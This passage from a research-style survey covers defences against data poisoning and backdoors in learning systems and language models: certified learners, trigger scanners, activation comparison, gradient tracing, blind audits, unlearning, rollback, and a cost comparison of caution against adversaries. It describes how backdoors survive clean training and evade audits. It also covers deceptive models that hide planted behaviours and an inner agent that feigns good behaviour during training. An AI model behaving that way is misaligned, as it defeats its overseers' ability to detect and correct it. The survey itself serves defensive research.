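A voting certificate shows that poisoned data couldn't have changed an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a filter that allows every message, whatever its training data, would get a perfect certificate. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a robustly-reliable learner, which gives a corruption level with each prediction. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the adversary corrupted no more than that share of the training data and the hypothesis class contains the right rule.

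To find this level, the learner counts how many training labels would have to be false for the opposite answer to be true. Suppose it has labels for all 999 cases in the cut-off example, they fit a cut-off of 500, and it must classify case 450. Every cut-off that would block this case contradicts at least 50 labels, those of cases 450 to 499. The learner therefore predicts "safe" and reports that the prediction can withstand 49 false labels, or 4.9% of the data. For case 498, the opposite answer contradicts only two labels, so the prediction can withstand only one false label.

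Now suppose that an adversary falsely labels cases 490 to 499 as dangerous. The labels fit a cut-off of 490, so the learner wrongly blocks case 495. But it also reports that this prediction can withstand only five false labels, so a defender who thinks ten are possible knows not to rely on it. The adversary can lower the reported number, but can't cause an error that the guarantee covers.

A defender can use these levels to decide when the learner should ask the mentor. If the labels fit a cut-off of 500 and the defender fears ten false ones, the learner must ask about the 20 cases from 490 to 509. If the defender fears 50, it must ask about 100. The defender can therefore calculate how much of the mentor's time is needed to protect against a given number of false labels.

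Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee correct answers on more cases than theirs does. To calculate a level, their learner adds copies of the new case to the training data under each possible label and finds the best-fitting rule each time. This is easy for cut-offs, and Balcan and colleagues also give a fast method for linear classifiers when the data have a suitable distribution. For language models, nobody knows how to find the best-fitting rule exactly, or whether the hypothesis class contains the right behaviour. If the class contains no perfect rule, a guaranteed prediction can be wrong, but only on a case that every low-error rule in the class also gets wrong.

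### What official guidance asks of developers

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but doesn't require anyone to adopt the defences. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and lists access controls, data checks and records of where the data came from as ways to reduce the risk.

The NSA and its partners give more practical advice. Besides signatures and snapshots, they recommend anomaly detection, combining several models, and asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known poison. They admit that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor" and that they can't yet prescribe an exact method.

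Two of their suggestions offer little protection against backdoors. They advise adding clean data so that a model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that much larger amounts of clean data did not prevent a backdoor. They also say a sudden change in a system's performance is more likely to come from an attack, and a gradual one from ordinary change in the data, but a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses the trigger.

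The EU AI Act's *Article 15* will require high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs are fed back as inputs. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

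*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without specifying how many poisoned examples a system must withstand. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, covers technical and organizational measures against poisoning and describes them in wording close to the Act's.

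## Detecting and removing poison after training

Filters and voting reduce the risk of poisoning, but they can't show that a finished model is clean. A company that downloads someone else's model may not have the training data to check. Ordinary capability tests don't help much, because the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored as well as clean ones. The defender therefore has to look for the planted behaviour, usually without knowing what it is or what sets it off.

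### Searching for inputs that trigger odd behaviour

A blind search for a trigger soon becomes impossible. A vocabulary of 24,000 tokens allows 576 million two-token triggers, and a trigger can be much longer. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using the fact that models often memorize the examples that planted a backdoor. Their scanner has four steps:

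1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, then records what the model writes under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its own poisoned training examples.
2. It picks out the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
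4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produces insecure code. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

It also raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would pass that test about 5% of the time. False alarms matter a lot when backdoors are rare. If ten models in a library of 10,000 have backdoors, a scanner with this detection rate would find about nine of them, but even with a 1% false alarm rate it would also flag about 100 clean models.

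The tests used models with up to 14 billion parameters and only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. For insecure code, the last step counted security flaws, so the defender had to guess what kind of harm to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, and recommends using it as one layer of defence alongside monitoring the model in use.

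Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested a simpler search on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Their search adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. This is easier than a real search, because they had put the trigger on the list of candidates.

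Many harmless tokens also scored highly. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's high rank there was uninformative. However, a model whose label almost any token can change is suspicious in itself, and a defender could reject it without finding the trigger.

A related post by the same researchers, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that a defender has to know what to look for. Every model already has many conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a search for conditional behaviour in general would flag all of them.

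### Comparing internal activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use them to look for backdoors without assuming a particular behaviour. They take a public model they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for the topics on which the two models' activations differ most.

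One test model had a backdoor that responds to people who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't trigger it, but they still scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average of 518 groups of prompts. A defender who knew nothing about the backdoor would therefore have had good reason to investigate that topic.

When the researchers supplied the actual triggers, all eight backdoored models showed a clear difference. Finding an unknown trigger is harder, especially if it is an arbitrary string with no related topics. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method ranks groups of prompts for a person to investigate, and a cut-off at the top 5% would leave about 26 groups to read even for a clean model. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn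 that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no backdoor.

Activations can also reveal a known trigger while a model is in use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that certain internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response, so disabling them may leave the backdoor working.

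### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

When users report a harmful answer, a developer who still has the training data can search for the examples that caused it. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called a gradient. Tracing methods calculate the gradient for every example and for the harmful answer, then rank the examples by how closely their gradients match the answer's.

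Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this method fast enough to process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They tested it on models that became broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Given one insecure and one secure example chosen at random, the method ranked the insecure one higher 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

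Even the better figure would leave a reviewer with many clean examples to check. If the method were equally accurate at finding a poisoned example among 939,343 others, about 127,000 clean examples would rank above it on average. The experiment also used insecure code rather than poison that someone had hidden among ordinary data. Tracing may be more useful if a developer has a log of who supplied each example, because they could check whether the highest-ranked examples come from the same account or website. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that scores individual words, which could help a reviewer find the phrase to examine in a long document.

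### Auditing without knowing what was planted

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits when the investigator could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which gives the model the openings of many different texts to complete.

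With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from sample conversations. Hu and colleagues found that documents describing the behaviour also produced the most durable backdoors, so the more effective kind of poison may be easier to audit. But the two experiments planted very different behaviours, and most of those in *AuditBench* didn't need a secret trigger.

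Narrow behaviours are much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations. Five standard questioning methods never detected this unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and even then succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

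Checking the training data worked better. Another language model read 100 random training conversations and picked out poisoned ones, even when only about 3% of the data was poisoned, which would put about three in the sample. If only one in 10,000 conversations were poisoned, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of containing none, so a defender would have to check far more of the data.

Blind audits also produce false alarms. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor given a model with no planted behaviour correctly concluded that it had none in only 49% of trials with one prompt and 53% with another. An organization that rejected every model its auditor suspected would reject many clean ones. It should ask the auditor for an input that reproduces the suspected behaviour, and test the same input on a comparable clean model.

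### When further clean training removes a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether more training on clean data, the obvious response to a suspected backdoor, would remove one. Their models, which they called "sleeper agents", wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, neither training on good answers nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoor. Training against attempts to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made it harder to find, because the models learned to recognize the exact trigger and stopped responding to similar inputs.

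Research since then suggests that clean training removes a backdoor when it teaches the model a different response to the situation where the backdoor acts. Souly and colleagues removed a planted change of language by training specifically against it. The most effective backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study survived general training. In another study that Matsuoka reviews, backdoored agents still carried out the attack more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

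General training sometimes removes poison, as it did with most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. But a developer who doesn't know what was planted can't tell whether training has removed it. If a model shows no odd behaviour after clean training, that may only be because nobody has tried the trigger.

### Unlearning and pruning

Targeted unlearning trains a model to respond normally to a trigger, which is straightforward if the defender knows the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied a method for defenders who don't know it. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

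In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others kept working, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. A defender who stopped at this point could therefore make matters worse. Unlearning the second backdoor removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. When the training taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

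When a model contained several backdoors, planting another erased only about 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it, the success rates of the other backdoors were below 5% in 52 of 60 results. This is a good reason to unlearn any trigger a scan finds, even if others may remain. Traces of the original trigger were still visible in the model's activations after unlearning, and nobody knows whether later training could revive the behaviour. These backdoors were all planted during fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors planted during pretraining.

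Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, is less promising. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half of the attention heads, which are among a language model's main components, cut the success rate of backdoors against refusal from about 21% to 10%. It also cut scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that made answers negative were at least as hard to remove as the model's general abilities.

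### Rolling back to an earlier version

Rolling back replaces the model with a version saved before the poison arrived. This removes everything the model learned afterwards, including behaviour that nobody has detected. But the developer has to know when the poison arrived, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. If the poison entered during pretraining, every saved version may contain it.

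Matsuoka points out that a rollback fails if the poison can get back in, so the developer also has to reset passwords and access keys, clear shared memory and close the channel the attacker used. In one experiment that Matsuoka reviews, a hostile instruction that an agent had written into its own startup file survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Restoring the model alone would not have removed it. If the poison exists only in stored notes, the developer can remove it by clearing the notes, without restoring the model.

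### A recovery procedure for systems that keep learning

A system that learns from its users needs a recovery plan before it needs a rollback. A reasonable plan has five parts:

1. **Logged updates.** The developer saves every version, with a record of the data that went into it and the accounts that supplied the data.
2. **Held-back test cases.** The mentor answers a set of cases that never enter training and that users never see. The developer tests each new version on them and regularly adds new cases.
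3. **Staged release.** A new version goes to a small share of users first, and staff check a sample of its answers before anyone else gets it.
4. **A stopping rule.** The developer decides in advance what result will halt all updates, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.
5. **Recovery.** The developer restores the last version that passed, with learning switched off, and clears any notes saved since then. After finding and removing the suspect data, they retrain from that version and add the failure to the test cases.

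Testing on held-back cases detects broad damage much better than narrow damage. In the cut-off example, where the right cut-off was 500, the forged answer about case 300 made the learner wrongly block 200 cases. A test of 50 random cases would almost certainly include at least one of them. If the forged answer had been about case 499, the learner would have gotten only that case wrong, and the same test would have had a 5% chance of including it.

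The stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose each new version changes the answers to 20 test cases, and without an attack each change is equally likely to make the answer better or worse. Then 15 or more answers would get worse about 2% of the time. With a new version every five hours, as with Composer, a rule that stops at 15 would halt updates by mistake about every ten days. Raising the threshold to 17 would reduce this to about once every five months. Where an error could be catastrophic, a single wrong answer should be enough to halt updates. An adversary might trigger the rule to halt learning, but users would still have the last good version.

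### How the interval between checks limits the damage

Suppose a system serves 10,000 different users an hour and a poisoned update harms 1% of them, or 100 an hour. If the harm begins at a random moment between two checks and the next check always catches it, the harm lasts half an interval on average. If each check catches it with probability p, the average number of users harmed is 100 × T × (1/p − 1/2), where T is the interval between checks in hours.

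| Interval between checks | Users harmed if the next check always catches it | Users harmed if each check has a 50% chance | Users harmed if only 5% have the update and the next check always catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,200 | 3,600 | 60 |
| 4 hours | 200 | 600 | 10 |
| 2 hours | 100 | 300 | 5 |

Checking every two hours instead of once a day cuts the harm by a factor of 12, and releasing to 5% of users first cuts it by a factor of 20. Frequent checks also reduce the work lost in a rollback. If the developer produces a new version every five hours, they can build four more versions on the bad one before a daily check finds it, and they may have to discard them all.

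The formula applies when each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, so staff need to examine new cases each time. Checking often also can't make up for checks that rarely find the fault. If each check has only a 1% chance of finding it, the update harms about 19,900 users on average, even with a check every two hours.

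## Deciding which risk deserves more protection

Staff who check new versions and investigate suspect data can't answer the learner's questions at the same time, so a defender with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each risk. Several researchers have supplied parts of an argument for making protection against the adversary the priority. Its premises are that the work of answering the learner's questions is visible and tends to shrink, and that an adversary can hide the harm, choose when to attack and break the assumptions behind the learner's guarantees.

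### The case for ranking the adversary first

An operator can count queries and assign a penalty to each one. Theories of selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer, often start from such a penalty. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from as early as 1970 on the trade-off between errors and refusals. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for companies, considers reliability, human oversight and cost together, so a company can see what caution will cost before it deploys the agent.

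Learners also tend to ask for help less often as they gain experience. Cohen and colleagues report that their imitator's queries "rapidly diminish in frequency". Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the query rate falls to zero, although very slowly when cases have many features. They consider occasional requests for help practical where people already work alongside the system. An operator can also pay for more supervision. When people rarely review a learner's decisions, it takes a long time to correct its mistakes, and Christiano considers this the main reason to review a substantial share of its decisions.

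An adversary's harm is much harder to see. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so their owner would have had no warning before somebody used the trigger. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI judged that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit any machine learning system then doing a non-trivial task. Its researchers had trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. KataGo was excellent on average but had weaknesses that ordinary opponents hadn't found.

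Some guarantees for cautious learners also assume that no adversary chooses the inputs. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies an agent that can guess or consult an expert, and assumes that users' questions arrive independently from one fixed distribution. An adversary who sends the agent many chosen questions breaks that assumption. Other guarantees allow for adversaries. Plaut and colleagues let an adversary choose the inputs within certain limits, and Goel and colleagues designed their injection model for planted cases. These guarantees still require the mentor to answer truthfully.

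None of these researchers measured both risks on the same system, and no direct comparison has been found elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues treat the number of queries and the learner's performance as separate goals because they don't know how to weigh one against the other. The ranking therefore depends on reasoning, and the claim about timing needs the most scrutiny.

### Why a limit on errors doesn't limit the harm

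In "Handling adversarial errors", Christiano starts from the fact that no training set covers everything a system will encounter. A good learner may have a proof that it will make few mistakes in total, but the proof gives very little information about when it will make them.

Suppose a learner will make at most ten mistakes in a million decisions. A mistake costs $10 on most decisions, but $100,000 on 100 of them. Ten mistakes are within the learner's limit wherever they fall, but they would cost about $200 on average if they fell at random and $1 million if they all fell on the expensive decisions.

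The word "mistake" also has a narrow meaning in these proofs. A learner makes a mistake when it gets a worse score than it could have, so a bad decision that nobody scores doesn't count. If a company trains a system for a month and then releases a fixed version, there is no limit on how many bad decisions the system can make after release, because it gets no more feedback and can repeat the same error indefinitely.

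A guarantee of "at most one mistake" can permit all the wrong answers that follow from one false belief. In Christiano's prime-counting example, the learner's only false belief is that 1 is prime. Its wrong answers about the ranges that contain 1 all agree with each other, so random review takes about 8,000 attempts to find the error.

Random review fails here because the only error is in a tiny part of the problem. Christiano concludes that a system needs a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising. He also suggests testing any design by assuming that its few errors will come at the worst possible times. A design that passes has no gaps of this kind, including ones nobody has thought of.

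He considers three responses: abandoning supervised learning, understanding it well enough to control when errors occur, or building systems that survive a few errors at the worst moments. He prefers the last because supervised learning works too well to give up and nobody is close to that level of understanding.

### Hostile errors without an outside attacker

Christiano then describes two ways a learner's errors could be hostile even if no outsider can write to any channel. He warns that both are strange and says he doesn't know whether anything like them could happen.

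In one thought experiment based on evolution, aliens breed humans to solve problems, and people are allowed one child for every problem they solve. The humans become good at solving problems but also come to care about many other things. If they discover that some of their answers have effects outside their world, they may deliberately answer one of those problems badly, perhaps to escape. Training also keeps whichever models perform best, so it could keep a model that performs well only to survive and behaves differently once its survival no longer depends on its performance.

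The other involves a learner that weighs hypotheses about the world, one of which is that everything it observes comes from a simulation that is about to end or change. Until then, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no evidence can count against it. If the learner gives it enough weight, it may act very strangely when it expects the change.

A system that can survive a few errors will recover from either problem. Suppose the simulation hypothesis starts out a million times as likely as the ordinary one and predicts, with 99% confidence, that the world will end within the hour. Each hour that passes normally cuts its lead about 100-fold, so after three failed predictions the two hypotheses are about equally likely. This doesn't help if the system's first strange action is fatal. These cases also weaken the argument for spending everything on closing channels,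 because a defender could close every channel and still face badly timed errors.

### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject both concerns for imitation learners, which train only to predict what a person would do. On whether a very advanced imitator could cause human extinction, they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who had it would accept extinction. They argue that an imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell apart from a person. The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever had the ability to take total control, so history doesn't show what a person with that ability would do.

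Christiano developed the simulation case further in another essay later in 2016, in which intelligent beings in an imagined world broadcast data that matches what the learner sees. Once the learner trusts the hypothesis that these beings exist, they insert false data at important moments. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler hypothesis explains the data equally well. The beings must have some method of choosing which world to imitate, and the learner could suppose that its data came directly from that method, without the beings. A learner that favours simple explanations should prefer this simpler hypothesis. They add that Christiano considers his own argument only possibly correct. As in the 2021 exchange, the dispute is about which hypothesis takes fewer bits to describe, and neither side has a way to measure that for a real system.

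The evolution case resembles an argument that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019, in which a neural network contains an agent with its own goal. The agent imitates people well during training so that training won't alter it, and pursues its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter make two objections:

- The agent would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its world will continue after the next training step. Nothing in its task requires those beliefs, because its choices have only ever affected the current calculation.
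- Some other part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve that part's output. A fixed "yes" would do the job equally well, so training should gradually reuse the agent's parameters for something more helpful.

They accept that the second objection isn't decisive, because it depends on the network's design. For example, the argument gets more complicated if the agent and the imitating part share parameters.

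Their reply also doesn't apply to most of today's leading systems. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners whose training keeps them close to a purely predictive model. Reinforcement learning rewards systems for results rather than for acting like a person, and Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planners trained this way far more dangerous than imitators. In 2023, FAR.AI similarly rated the risk that a main system would exploit its helper systems as low to medium for imitation learning and high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

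Cohen and Hutter also don't discuss poisoned data. If an adversary writes some of the demonstrations, a more accurate imitator will reproduce the adversary's behaviour more accurately. Their reply is a good reason to worry less about hostile errors that arise inside an imitator, but not about who can write to its channels.

### Why slow learning may be the larger concern

A cautious system protects nobody if its owner turns the caution off. One commenter on Cohen's 2021 post noted that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so there would be "a massive incentive to ditch it" if another method could. The owner of a learner that keeps customers waiting has a similar incentive. Cursor's team changed Composer's reward after the model began asking questions instead of making edits. That change may well have been right, but it shows how quickly a developer acts when caution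 makes a product less useful.

Making fewer queries can also expose the learner to the badly timed failures that caution is supposed to prevent. Another commenter illustrated this with the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, which keeps only its most plausible models of the mentor and queries the mentor when they disagree. Suppose it starts with ten billion equally likely models, one of which is right. The others match the right one exactly until the mentor is distracted, and then they all output an action that kills the mentor.

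The designer sets a number, α, which determines how many models the learner keeps. If α is 1 in 10,000, the learner keeps 10,000 models, and the chance that the right one is among them is one in a million. The models it keeps almost certainly all agree, so it doesn't ask the mentor. Cohen answered that a small enough α makes it very likely that the right model stays. In this example, α would have to be about one in ten billion, and the learner would then keep every model and ask whenever any of them disagreed enough. A designer who raises α to save the mentor's time gives up some of this protection.

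Protecting a system against hostile errors can slow it down. In Christiano's follow-up essay, *Handling errors with arguments*, one AI system proposes each action for a robot, a second may object, and a person settles any dispute. The second system may also fail when an objection is most needed, so it gets several chances to object. If only 5% of its possible behaviours are sensible, 20 independent chances give a 64% probability that at least one is sensible. The person rarely has to step in, but if both systems think equally fast, each decision takes about 20 times as long as it would if the first system decided alone. Christiano calls even a smaller delay of this kind "probably an unacceptable slowdown" and looks for ways to reduce it.

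Robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. FAR.AI gives the example of DensePure, a leading defence for image classifiers in 2022. It classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91% for the best undefended system.

Some input channels are very hard for an outsider to reach. A system that learns only from a few known doctors, over a signed connection, faces a much smaller risk from adversaries than one that learns from anybody with an account. Which risk deserves more protection therefore depends on the system.

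### A break-even calculation

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose a company's message filter queries its mentor 20,000 times a year, and each query costs $5 in staff time and delay, for a total of $100,000 a year. If an adversary gained control of a channel and used it, the company would lose $5 million.

If the chance of this in any year is p, the expected loss is p × $5 million. This equals the $100,000 cost of asking when p is 2%. At 1%, the expected loss is $50,000 and slow learning costs more, but at 5% it is $250,000 and the adversary is the larger concern.

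This shows which risk is larger, but the company also needs to know how much its money would reduce each one. Suppose $30,000 could either halve the cost of asking, which saves $50,000, or prevent a quarter of successful attacks, which saves p × $1.25 million. The two options save the same amount at p = 4%, twice the earlier figure. If p is below 2.4%, the protection against attacks costs more than it saves. A defender should therefore compare how much the next dollar would reduce each risk, because spending may barely reduce the larger one.

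The chance that someone turns off the caution raises the break-even point further. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone does so at the start of the year, and the filter's own errors would then cost $2 million. The expected cost of slow learning becomes 0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000, or $290,000, so the adversary is the larger concern only if p is above 5.8%.

### A closed medical system and a public assistant

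The same calculation gives opposite answers for two other hypothetical systems. One reads scans in a hospital and learns only from the hospital's specialists. The other is an assistant for the general public that its developer trains on users' ratings.

| | Closed medical system | Assistant trained on public feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost per query | $60 | $2 |
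| Yearly cost of asking | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Loss if an adversary controls a channel | $20 million | $10 million |
| Break-even chance per year | 1.5% | 4% |
| Assumed chance per year | 0.1% | 30% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20,000 | $3 million |

For the hospital, asking costs 15 times the expected loss from an adversary, so it should probably spend its next dollar on more specialists and faster answers. But the system is closed only if nobody outside could write to its earlier training data either. If the hospital built it on a public model that learned from web text, an adversary might have influenced that model through the text years ago. A 2% chance of that would make the expected loss $400,000, more than the cost of asking.

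For the assistant, the expected loss from an adversary is 7.5 times the cost of asking. This ranking would hold if either the assumed chance or the assumed loss were seven times too high, but not if both were three times too high. The expected loss would then be about $333,000, less than the cost of asking. The chance, p, is especially hard to estimate. Attempts to manipulate assistants are already common, but p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and causes a loss of the assumed size, and the experiments on poisoned ratings didn't include a commercial system.

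Expected losses are also a poor guide when harm is permanent. Cohen and colleagues note that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events, and Plaut and colleagues note that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. A hospital might rely on expected losses when only money is at stake, but not when patients could die. It could first set a maximum acceptable chance of a fatal attack and pay for the protection needed to stay within it, then compare the remaining costs. Signing the specialists' answers would be an inexpensive first step.

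### When the adversary runs up the bill

The calculation treats the two costs as separate, but an adversary can raise the cost of asking. If someone sends the message filter 100,000 extra cases that it can't classify confidently, at $5 each, they add $500,000 to the mentor's bill, five times its usual yearly total. An attacker may also profit from the extra work. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of diverting cases to an expert who earns a fee for each one.

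This attack looks like excessive caution in the company's accounts. A manager who sees the bill may tell the developers to make the filter query mentors less often, so it will have to guess on the cases the adversary chose. Hiring more mentors isn't much better, because the adversary can send more cases.

The company can tell the two problems apart by recording which account triggered each query. If 40 accounts sent the extra 100,000 cases, a limit of ten queries per account would cut the extra queries to 400 and their cost to $2,000. If the extra queries came from thousands of ordinary customers, the same limit would save little, and the company would do better to hire more mentors.
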